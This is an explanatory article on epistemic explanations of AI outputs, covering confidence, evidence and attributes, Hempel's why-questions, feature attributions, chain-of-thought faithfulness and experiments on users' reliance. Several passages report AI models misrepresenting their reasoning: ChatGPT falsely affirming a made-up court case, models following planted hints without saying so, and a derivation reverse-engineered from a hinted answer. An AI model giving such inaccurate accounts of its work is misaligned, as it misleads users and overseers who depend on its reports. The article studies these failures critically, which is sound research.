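# Epistemic explanations of AI outputs: conveying confidence, evidence and attributes of individual results

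## What an epistemic explanation is

An epistemic explanation of an AI output gives the grounds for believing that output. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief, and an output, or result, is one answer, classification, prediction or recommendation that a system gives in one case. People who act on an output, such as a doctor with a computer-read scan or a bank clerk with a credit score, have to decide how far to believe it, and an epistemic explanation helps them decide. A causal explanation, by contrast, sets out what made the system produce the output. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, has mostly worked on causal explanations. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) observed in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* that most approaches in the literature could usually produce only causal explanations.

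Suppose a patient too ill to leave bed has a cough and a fever, and a radiographer X-rays the chest with a portable machine. An AI system reads the film and reports pneumonia with 82% confidence. A causal explanation of this output could be a heat map, a copy of the film with colour over the pixels that led to the system's answer. An epistemic explanation would state the 82% confidence and the evidence for and against pneumonia. The fever and a hazy white patch in the lower right lung support the diagnosis, while a normal white blood cell count weighs against it. The explanation would also mention that the film came from a portable machine, because bedside films tend to be less clear than those from the fixed machines in an X-ray department.

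The heat map shows the doctor which part of the film the answer came from, but not how often a patch of that kind turns out to be pneumonia or how well the system reads bedside films.

### Two kinds of why-question

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished two kinds of "why" question. Someone who asks an explanation-seeking question already accepts a fact and wants to know how it came about. One of Hempel's examples is why the television apparatus on Ranger VI, an American Moon probe, failed.

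A reason-seeking question, which Hempel also called epistemic, does not assume that the statement it asks about is true. Suppose someone remarks that a man must have died of a heart attack, and a listener asks why. On Hempel's reading, the listener wants reasons to believe the remark. A suitable reply would be that the man clutched his chest before he fell. A description of how a clot blocked an artery would not be suitable, since it assumes that he died of a heart attack. Hempel suggested wording such questions more clearly as "Why should it be believed that p?", where p is the statement at issue.

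He also thought the two kinds were connected. On his theory, to explain an event is to show from general laws and particular facts that it was to be expected, so a good explanation of an event is also a reason to believe that it happened. But a reason to believe something does not always explain it. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, retell a well-known objection to Hempel's theory, in which the height of a flagpole is calculated from the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun. The shadow is an excellent reason to believe that the pole has that height, but it does not explain why. Much medical evidence is of this sort. The white patch on the film is an effect of the pneumonia, if there is pneumonia, and the doctor infers the disease from the patch.

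### Three questions behind "why pneumonia?"

A doctor who reads the X-ray system's report and asks "why pneumonia?" could have any of three questions in mind.

*What made the system report pneumonia?* The answer is about the software and its input. It describes which pixels mattered and what the system had learned from earlier X-rays. This question has a correct answer as long as the system reported pneumonia, even if the patient's lungs are healthy.

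*What made the patient ill?* This is a medical question, and the answer might be bacteria that took hold after a bout of influenza. The question presupposes that the patient does have pneumonia, and inspecting the software won't answer it.

Hempel's epistemic question is what grounds there are to believe a claim, such as that a patient has pneumonia. The question leaves open whether the claim is true. A good answer can draw on any relevant evidence, including facts the AI system did not use, such as a blood test that the image-reading software never received.

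A causal explanation can therefore be entirely correct even when the output it explains is wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls this property explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is correct. A faithful heat map for a mistaken diagnosis shows how the mistake arose, but it warns the doctor only if they can tell from the map that something has gone wrong.

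Conversely, there can be good grounds for a conclusion that had nothing to do with how someone reached it. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a doctoral thesis on explanation in dialogue, imagines a doctor who recommends surgery on intuition and, when the patient asks why, cites studies showing that surgery is the most effective treatment. The studies may be excellent grounds for surgery, but they are not why the doctor recommended it. This gap is sometimes harmless, but it matters in another of Berman's imagined cases. A social insurance agency rejects a claim for sickness benefit, saying that the applicant could do other work, but the caseworker actually suspects fraud because of the applicant's neighbourhood. An applicant who wants to contest that decision needs to know its real cause, even if there are also sound reasons for the outcome.

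### The main kinds of causal explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it raised or lowered the output. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case, and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. The scores can be shown as a heat map for the pixels of an image, or as a bar chart for tabular data. Berman describes a neural network that the Swedish public employment service has used since 2020 to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. The tool lists ten factors that influenced each assessment, such as city of residence, but doesn't explain how they contributed, and one caseworker reported being unable to tell what decided the outcome.

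A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of someone who missed a train but would have caught it if they had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. For the X-ray, a counterfactual might be that the system would have reported clear lungs if the patch had been a little fainter.

A *language model's written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the text it produces step by step before it answers. This text can look like both an account of how the model reached its answer and an argument for that answer, and it may fail as either. Berman cites two experiments from 2023. In one, the written reasoning left out stereotypes that had influenced the answers. In the other, the answers did not always depend on the reasoning.

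Users can easily mistake such an explanation for the answer to a different question. *Explanation from Specification* (2020), a paper on the theory of explanation, stresses the difference between explaining a learned model and explaining the phenomenon it models. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) raises the concern that people lose sight of this difference. Its first experiment tested whether lay users who see a counterfactual explanation of a prediction come to regard the features in it as causes in the world. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) describes users' more general habit of inferring information that an explanation never contained, and attributes it mainly to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe that they understand a system in more detail than they do. A doctor who sees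 the heat map glow over the lower right lung may conclude that the system has found an infection there, but the map shows only that those pixels raised the score.

### Confidence, evidence and attributes

An epistemic explanation has up to three kinds of content.

**Confidence** is the stated probability or degree of certainty that the output is correct. It is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, if the system reports pneumonia with 82% confidence on a set of films, about 82% of them should show pneumonia. A system that attached 82% to every report and was right on 82% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the doctor tell which reports were correct. Confidence therefore also needs discrimination, meaning that it is higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones.

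**Evidence** consists of facts about the case or the world that make the output more or less likely to be true, such as a finding, a source or a similar past case. What is offered as evidence must itself be true. Berman recounts that in 2023 two American lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had supplied was real, which is a clear reason-seeking question. ChatGPT falsely replied that the case existed and that legal databases held it.

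**Attributes** are facts about the result that bear on its reliability but are not evidence about the case itself, such as the quality and age of the inputs or the system's record on similar cases. Phillips and colleagues describe a bird classifier that reports finding a bird in a photograph too blurred for it to name the species. The blur affects how much weight any answer deserves but is not evidence of the species. In the X-ray case, the use of a portable machine is an attribute, and it may also make the 82% less reliable if the developers worked out the system's confidence on films from fixed machines. The line between attributes and evidence is not always sharp. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the choice of machine is also a faint clue to the patient's condition.

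A probability directly answers a doctor who is asking whether to believe the report. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on how people explain things to each other, concluded that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. But that conclusion is about explanations of why events occur, which answer Hempel's explanation-seeking questions.

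Neither these three categories nor the name "epistemic explanation" is standard. Sovrano and colleagues doubt that a complete taxonomy of explanations is possible, and existing schemes classify them differently. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, which covers both epistemic and causal explanations. A survey of experiments, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), classes a model's uncertainty, feature attribution and counterfactuals as information about a prediction, and the model's accuracy and training data as information about the model. In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) propose a different set of three categories, consisting of reasons, counterfactuals and confidence. Their set has no separate category for attributes, and it includes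 counterfactuals, which describe how the system behaves and are causal under the definitions above.

The nearest established word is "justification", but authors use it differently. Miller uses it for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system made it. The justifications in Biran and McKeown's *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* are closer in purpose to epistemic explanations because they are meant to help users decide whether a prediction is accurate. For Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), a justification gives reasons meant to make a decision acceptable to the people it affects. This is further from an epistemic explanation, because a decision can be acceptable even if the prediction behind it is false, and someone arguing for acceptance has little motive to mention the normal blood count.

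"Epistemic" has other uses. Berman uses it for explanations of a speaker's basis for a judgement, and requires them to be faithful to the system's actual reasoning, which makes them causal explanations in the sense used here. Valentino and Freitas describe another use, from the philosophy of science, in which a theory of explanation is epistemic if it treats explanations as arguments from which the event being explained follows, and ontic if it treats them as placing that event in a pattern of causes or regularities in the world.

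An epistemic explanation is most likely to be confused with *epistemic uncertainty*, an engineering term for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. If the X-ray system was trained on very few bedside films, it will be uncertain about such films, and more data could reduce that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the case itself. For example, two diseases can leave the same shadow on a film, and further training will not help the system tell them apart. *Ensured* (2024) uses "epistemic uncertainty" in this technical sense when it extends an existing explanation method to show how changes in the inputs would alter the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction. An epistemic explanation may well report epistemic uncertainty as part of its statement of confidence, but it also covers much more.

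### Calibrating trust and raising it

The usual aim of an epistemic explanation is trust calibration, a match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is, either overall or case by case. Dorsch and Moll define it case by case, as the degree to which people follow the system when it is accurate and depart from it when it is not. Calibration can fail through overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, as when the doctor starts antibiotics for a pneumonia the patient does not have, or through underreliance, which is rejecting the system when it is right. Google PAIR's design guide *Explainability Trust* advises that users should not trust an AI product completely, and that explanations should help them know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement.

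Raising trust is a different aim. Suppose the system reports on 100 films and is right about 82, and a wary doctor accepts half of its reports at random. The doctor then follows about 41 correct reports and 9 wrong ones. If a more persuasive display led the doctor to accept every report, those numbers would double to 82 and 18, but the doctor would be no better at telling which reports to believe.

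The change still has some benefit, because the doctor now acts on twice as many correct reports. For this reason, Dorsch and Moll consider increased trust worthwhile when it overcomes algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a system's contribution even when it contains crucial information. The danger is that an explanation can be persuasive without being true. Miller notes that if the goal is to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. An explanation designed for calibration must also be able to lower trust. If the system is wrong about the patient's pneumonia, the normal blood count and the note about the portable machine should make the doctor trust the report less.

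## When the cause of an output is a reason to believe it

A heat map is a causal explanation, but a doctor may also treat it as evidence. The report of pneumonia becomes more credible if the colour lies over a white patch in the lung, and less credible if it lies over the corner of the film where the hospital prints its name. Whether a causal explanation can serve as evidence depends on how the two kinds of why-question are connected, which Hempel set out in some detail.

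### Explaining a fact and explaining an output

Hempel held that an explanation must show that an event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. He concluded that an adequate answer to an explanation-seeking question ("Why did this happen?") is always also a potential answer to the corresponding epistemic question ("Why believe that it happened?"). The answer is only potential because someone who asks for an explanation already accepts that the event happened. It becomes an actual reason for belief when someone can establish the explaining facts without relying on the event itself.

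The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations are poor grounds for expecting what they explain. Syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a late disease of the brain, so an earlier infection seems to explain why a patient has it. Yet most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so the infection alone gives little reason to expect it. Hempel replied that the infection alone is therefore not an adequate explanation. Otherwise, one could explain a man's win in the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he had bought a ticket. This reply preserves the claim that a good explanation gives grounds for expecting what it explains, but it rules out much of what people ordinarily call explanation. It would rule out most heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed to a score without showing that those pixels were enough to produce the report.

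A reason to believe something need not explain it, as the flagpole's shadow showed. Hempel thought that every explanation needed a general law, but grounds for belief don't need one. Measurements can strongly support the belief that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without explaining why it does. He was less sure about Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. They are an excellent reason to predict a fever, though few people would say that they explain it. He suggested that people may hesitate only because they doubt that measles always follows the spots. A doctor who wants to know whether a child has measles doesn't need to settle whether the spots explain the fever, because they are good grounds for the diagnosis either way.

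When the thing explained is a model's output, "Why does the system report pneumonia?" corresponds to the epistemic question "Why should it be believed that the system reports pneumonia?" A full causal explanation answers that question, but the doctor can already see the report on the screen. The doctor wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, which is a different claim that Hempel's principle does not cover. For the explanation to support that claim, a further premise is needed, that reports with this kind of cause are usually true.

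An explanation that traces the causes further back still needs that premise. Suppose someone explains that the patient has pneumonia, that the infection left a patch on the film, and that the patch led the system to report pneumonia. If the doctor's only evidence for the infection is the report, this explanation adds no support to the diagnosis. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. Astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the hydrogen, helium and calcium in its atmosphere, and the lines may be their only evidence that those elements are there. The lines can still be strong evidence, but only because established theory connects them with the elements. For the system's report, knowledge of how often such reports are right provides the connection with the disease.

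### Four cases

Suppose 82 of every 100 pneumonia reports are correct, and an auditor sorts 100 of them by what the system responded to. In 70 cases it responded to a white patch in the lung, and 63 of those reports were correct. In the other 30 it responded to the hospital's printed label, and 19 were correct.

If the heat map shows that the system responded to the patch, that is a reason to believe the report, and the doctor can raise the probability of pneumonia from 82% to 90%. The 90% comes from the auditor's count, in which 63 of 70 such reports were correct. The map shows only that this report belongs with those 70. Without a count, the doctor could still reason from medical knowledge that pneumonia often causes such patches, and would know that the probability should rise but not by how much.

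If the map shows that the system responded to the label, the cause of the report is a reason to doubt it. The system may have learned that one hospital treats many pneumonia patients. The probability falls to 19 out of 30, or 63%. The label is no evidence that the lungs are clear, but the system's reliance on it removes much of the reason to treat the report as evidence about this patient. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, imagine a similar case. A dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer, and the system is on average more accurate than doctors with this dermatologist's experience. A heat map then shows that the system relied on pixels far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist good reason to disregard its answer. The system's average accuracy could not have identified this answer as one to doubt. The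 method works only if the map is faithful and the dermatologist is right that those pixels are irrelevant.

A reason to believe an output may also have had no part in causing it. Suppose a language model states from memory that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and a search tool then finds a supporting page in a national prescribing guide. The page did not influence the answer, but it is a reason to believe the answer, and probably a better one than any description the model could produce of its own workings.

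Finally, a cause may be of no use to the person who asked. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives the example of a bank that tells a refused loan applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". This is a reason for the refusal, but Besold and Uckelman compare it to telling a child "because I said so". On their account, a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the person act in a more informed way. More detail does not necessarily help. Berman sketches a faithful explanation of a credit decision by a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. The explanation states that 88 of 100 trees voted to reject, then begins to list the conditions that each tree applied. The vote count gives the applicant at least a hint of how one-sided the decision was, but the full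 list would run for pages and most applicants would learn nothing from it.

A causal explanation therefore helps a user decide what to believe if it distinguishes more accurate outputs from less accurate ones. A map that highlights both lungs on every X-ray, whether the report is right or wrong, may faithfully show what caused the report, but it gives the doctor no reason to change their 82% confidence in it.

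### Why feature attributions hide certainty

Some arithmetic shows a further weakness of feature attributions as grounds for belief. Many of them score inputs in log-odds. The odds of pneumonia are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The total log-odds, L, is a starting value plus the contributions of all the inputs, and the probability of pneumonia is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). A total of 0 means a probability of 50%.

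Suppose a system predicts pneumonia from a table of findings, with a starting value of 0. Anna's fever contributes +2.1 and her normal white cell count contributes −2.0. The sum is 0.1, which gives a probability of 52%. Ben's only finding that matters is a cough, which contributes +0.6 and gives a probability of 65%. On a bar chart of these contributions, Anna's longest bar is three and a half times the length of Ben's, yet the system's confidence is higher for Ben.

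Leaving out bars makes the display even more misleading. If it showed only the most important input, Anna's chart would be a single bar of +2.1, which on its own would mean 89%. Leaving out the starting value also misleads. If pneumonia is uncommon among the patients, the starting value might be −1.5, and then the same bars would mean 20% for Anna and 29% for Ben. Even a user who adds everything correctly gets only the model's own probability, which will be too extreme if the model is overconfident.

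The bars are a better guide than the percentage to what to check next. Anna's 52% comes from two strong findings that conflict, so repeating the blood test might settle the question. Another patient could also be at 52% because no finding counted for much, and repeating the same test would then probably achieve little. The percentage is still the better guide to whether to believe the output.

### Taking a model's reasons for causes in the world

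Users may also draw conclusions from a causal explanation about things other than the output's reliability or the model. Tešić and Hahn, in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse, without any mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

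People who read the counterfactuals were more willing than either of the other groups to recommend that Tom change these things to earn more. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the prediction. The explanations had changed their beliefs about what would raise a salary, but not about what was correlated with it. The exceptions were an advanced degree and the sector Tom worked in, which people already regarded as causes.

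The effect in this experiment was small, but a second one with 271 people found it again. The second experiment also tested a remedy, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe them. With the note, recommendations fell back to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction. Neither experiment measured whether people relied on the system when it was right. The mistake they reveal is about how the world works, because people took a correlation for a cause. In a clinic, that mistake could lead someone to think that lowering a blood value the model uses would cure the disease.

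### Must the stated basis be the real one?

A designer who wants to show grounds for an output must decide whether to include grounds the system did not use. Berman would not call these an explanation. In the thesis's terms, an explanation helps the listener understand the speaker's basis for a judgement, while an argument is meant to convince the listener of a claim. This position draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, which include saying only what one has evidence for and avoiding ambiguity. In one of Berman's examples, a man feels sure that it will rain but doesn't know why. If asked for his reasons, he should admit that he just has a strong feeling.

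The case for this view is strongest where people will use the answer again. A doctor who reads that the system relied on the white patch will be inclined to trust it on the next film that has a patch. If the system really relied on the hospital label, that trust is misplaced, even if the patch was there and the diagnosis was right. A fluent language model can also write an argument for almost any answer, so an argument alone is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A faithful account may at least expose a bad process. Berman restricts the demand to high-stakes decisions and accepts that a language learner who asks why one idiom is better than another may get more from a convincing argument.

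On the opposing view, a ground for believing an output is good if it is true, relevant and open to checking, whatever produced the output. The best example is simple arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal workings found that it partly used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. This description of its computation was inaccurate, but the method it described does prove that the sum is 95, and anyone can check it by hand.

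Checking an answer can expose an error even when the reader doesn't know its cause. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. The model may copy the 32 without mentioning the hint. A reader who adds the sides gets 30 and can reject the answer.

Unlike a sum, most evidence does not settle the question. The grounds for a diagnosis are partial, and the system or its designer selects which to show. A search for sources that support a diagnosis of pneumonia will probably find some whether or not the patient has it, so the user needs to know how the evidence was found and chosen, and in particular whether anyone looked for evidence against the answer. Each side is right about a different kind of ground. The origin of a ground does not matter if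 the user can check it and it settles the question, but it does matter if the ground is partial and someone has selected it. A label such as "source found after the answer was written" deals with Berman's worry about ambiguity, because it makes no claim about what caused the answer, but it does not address one-sided selection.

The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues separates some of these requirements. It sets out four principles for explainable AI:

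- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended users can understand them.
- *Explanation Accuracy*: they correctly reflect why the system generated the output or how its process works.
- *Knowledge Limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

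The Explanation principle alone does not require an explanation to be correct or informative. A source found afterwards could therefore satisfy Explanation and Meaningful while failing Explanation Accuracy. None of the four principles explicitly requires the evidence for an output to be true, or the system to state how confident it is. Knowledge Limits comes closest, but it concerns when a system should hold back an answer or flag it as unreliable, so a system could meet all four principles without giving the doctor the 82%.

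### Written reasoning that omits what drove the answer

The dispute matters most for language models, whose written reasoning can look like both an account of how the model reached its output and an argument for believing it. Researchers often rely on it as an account. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on such reasoning. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

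*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that for written reasoning to be faithful, information from the prompt should pass through it to the answer, with no shortcut around it. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Another is to plant a hint in the prompt and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 models that write out their "thinking" before they answer. Each of the 498 questions came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words relating to the hint appeared in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who read only the answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds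 of these cases. The share of thinking-only mentions ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

These figures are approximate. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which can appear in a text that does not admit to any influence. The search would also miss an admission that used other words. Some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the argument by Barez and colleagues, objects more broadly to such tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that most claims of unfaithfulness rest on hint tests. Other results suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but it can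 also be "performative", continuing long after the model has reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model's failure to mention an influence is therefore not a reliable sign that its answer is wrong.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be a good reason to believe an answer, as the sum of 36 and 59 shows, but sometimes it neither explains the answer nor supports it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that result. The derivation resembles Hempel's self-evidencing explanations.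 It is circular as grounds for the answer, because the only support for the 0.8 was the answer itself.

A reader who worked out the 0.8 independently would notice, but readers may not do this, and the view that checkable grounds are enough depends on it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people AI models' reasoning about moral scenarios, after inserting omissions, contradictions and invented details. People often trusted the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed, and a confident tone made them scrutinise it less. Moral scenarios have no answer key, so people may check more carefully where mistakes are easier to prove.

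### Which explanation a user needs

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring, which saves the time that checking takes. An explanation would therefore justify a doctor's trust in an AI system only if it gave the doctor good reason to think the system reliable and so to check it less. They doubt that explanations of a model's workings do this. Developers can measure reliability on test cases without any explanation, and an explainable model with little testing deserves no more trust than an opaque one that has succeeded on many more varied cases. Studying an explanation, such as a heat map, is also a form of monitoring.

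Ferrario and Loi argue that such explanations can help the doctor notice when the system is wrong. The AI system is no more reliable than before, but the doctor and the system together are, which gives patients a reason to trust the pair. This argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to test whether explanations help doctors catch more errors than the explanations cause. Ferrario and Loi call for studies that measure the accuracy of the pair.

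If they are right, the choice of explanation depends on what the user is about to do. A doctor who must decide within minutes whether to start antibiotics needs the calibrated confidence, the evidence on both sides and the note about the portable machine. The heat map is worth adding if the doctor has time to study it and can tell a suspicious map from a normal one. An applicant contesting a refusal of sickness benefit needs to know the real basis of the decision. A developer investigating why the system fails on films from one hospital also needs a faithful causal explanation, since a confidence figure would not reveal that the system had been reading the label.

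## Measuring whether users' trust is calibrated

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps a doctor follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many of these experiments take their basic concepts from older research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004).

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

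Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals in a situation where that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See describe two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty navigation system when they relied on it and failed to step in while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

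Trust can fail to match a machine's abilities in several ways. Lee and See use "calibration" to describe how well a person's level of trust matches what the machine can do. People overtrust a machine if their trust exceeds its abilities, and distrust it if their trust falls short. This is different from the calibration of the system's own confidence, which developers can check without users. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when ability changes. A doctor's trust has low resolution if she trusts a system that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time. Functional specificity is how far trust differs between a machine's functions, as when a doctor trusts the system on pneumonia but not on broken ribs. Explanations of individual outputs require trust to vary even more finely, from one X-ray to the next.

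### First answer, advice, final answer

The usual experiment follows the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on how people take advice from each other. Applied to the X-ray system, it has three steps:

1. The participant reads the film and gives a first answer.
2. The system's answer appears. One group of participants also sees an explanation, and the other does not.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

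The researchers know the correct answer for each film, so they can mark all three answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of this kind of decision, 20 of which asked for a first answer.

The simplest measures count how often people go along with the AI. *Agreement* and *switching* are defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) as:

- Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers
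- Switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

Neither depends on whether the AI was right. Overreliance and underreliance do:

- Overreliance = wrong AI answers followed ÷ all wrong AI answers
- Underreliance = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

These two still leave something out. A doctor who ends up agreeing with a wrong report may have been persuaded by it, or may have made the same mistake before seeing it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures that use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

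- Relative AI reliance = switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect user would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice, because some AI errors are random and give the user no sign that anything is wrong.

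### An example with 100 cases

Suppose each of 100 chest X-rays shows either pneumonia or clear lungs, and an AI system reads 70 of them correctly. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Users who see no explanation follow 63 of the 70 right answers and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. They reject the other 9 wrong answers, so 63 + 9 = 72 of their final answers are correct. Other users see one of two displays, A or B.

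To calculate the measures that need users' first answers, suppose also that users on their own correctly read 50 of the 70 films the AI gets right and 20 of the 30 it gets wrong, and that they never change an answer the AI agrees with.

| | No explanation | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 67 |
| Wrong AI answers followed (of 30) | 21 | 12 | 27 |
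| Correct final answers (of 100) | 72 | 74 | 70 |
| Agreement fraction | 84% | 68% | 94% |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 20% | 85% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 30% | 85% |
| Relative self-reliance | 45% | 90% | 15% |

Display A lowers how often users follow right advice from 90% to 80% and wrong advice from 70% to 40%, which doubles the gap between the two rates from 20 percentage points to 40. Because users become warier of all the advice, they avoid nine more of the AI's mistakes but reject seven more of its correct answers, a net gain of only two correct answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether following wrong advice or rejecting right advice does more harm.

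Designers who looked only at agreement or switching would choose Display B. But it lowers the number of correct answers to 70, which users could have reached by accepting every report unread. Users' final answers matched the AI's on 96% of films where it was right and 90% where it was wrong, but this gap comes entirely from films on which they had agreed with the AI from the start. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, in 17 of 20 cases each.

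Accuracy alone can also hide how people got there. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine users who accept half the advice of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and who are right in 50% of cases. One display raises their accuracy to 60% by making them choosier: they now accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another also raises it to 60%, but by making them accept 90%, and every answer they still reject is correct. To tell such cases apart, Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance as

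Q = (accuracy − worst possible accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − worst possible accuracy),

where the best and worst are for people who accept the same share of the advice. The choosy users score 1 and the others 0. In the 100-film example, Q is 0.56 without an explanation, 0.60 with display A and 0.50 with display B.

Studies define overreliance differently, so comparing their results requires checking which definition each one uses. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten counted every case of following wrong advice as overreliance, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two classified reliance by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. In the example, users without an explanation overrely in 21 of 30 cases by the first definition and in 11 of 20 by Schemmer and colleagues' definition.

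### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Of the 22 studies, 20 also asked participants to rate things such as their trust in the system or their confidence in their decisions. These ratings are a poor substitute for observing behavior. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI. This explanation raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant difference, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. But average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the explanation and 4.40 with it.

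*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported reliance thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. A display designed to get people to check the evidence could therefore lower their reported reliance even when it works as intended.

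Lee and See give several reasons why trust guides reliance without determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up is more work than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, because, as Dorsch and Moll point out, switching reflects whether people trust the system more than themselves, even if they trust neither very much. A doctor with little experience of chest films may defer to a system they consider mediocre. A trust rating at the end of a session also covers the system as a whole, so two doctors could give it the same rating although one followed its good reports and the other its bad ones.

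### Why accuracy may stay flat

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was high, but their final accuracy did not improve. When the AI's confidence was high, people had mostly given the same answer already. When it was low, the case was usually hard for people too, and their own answers were no better than the AI's.

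The 100-film example has the same problem in a milder form. Users and the AI both misread ten of the films, so someone who can only choose between their two answers cannot get more than 90 right. If users had misread the same 30 films as the AI, they would never have disagreed with it and would have got 70 right with any display.

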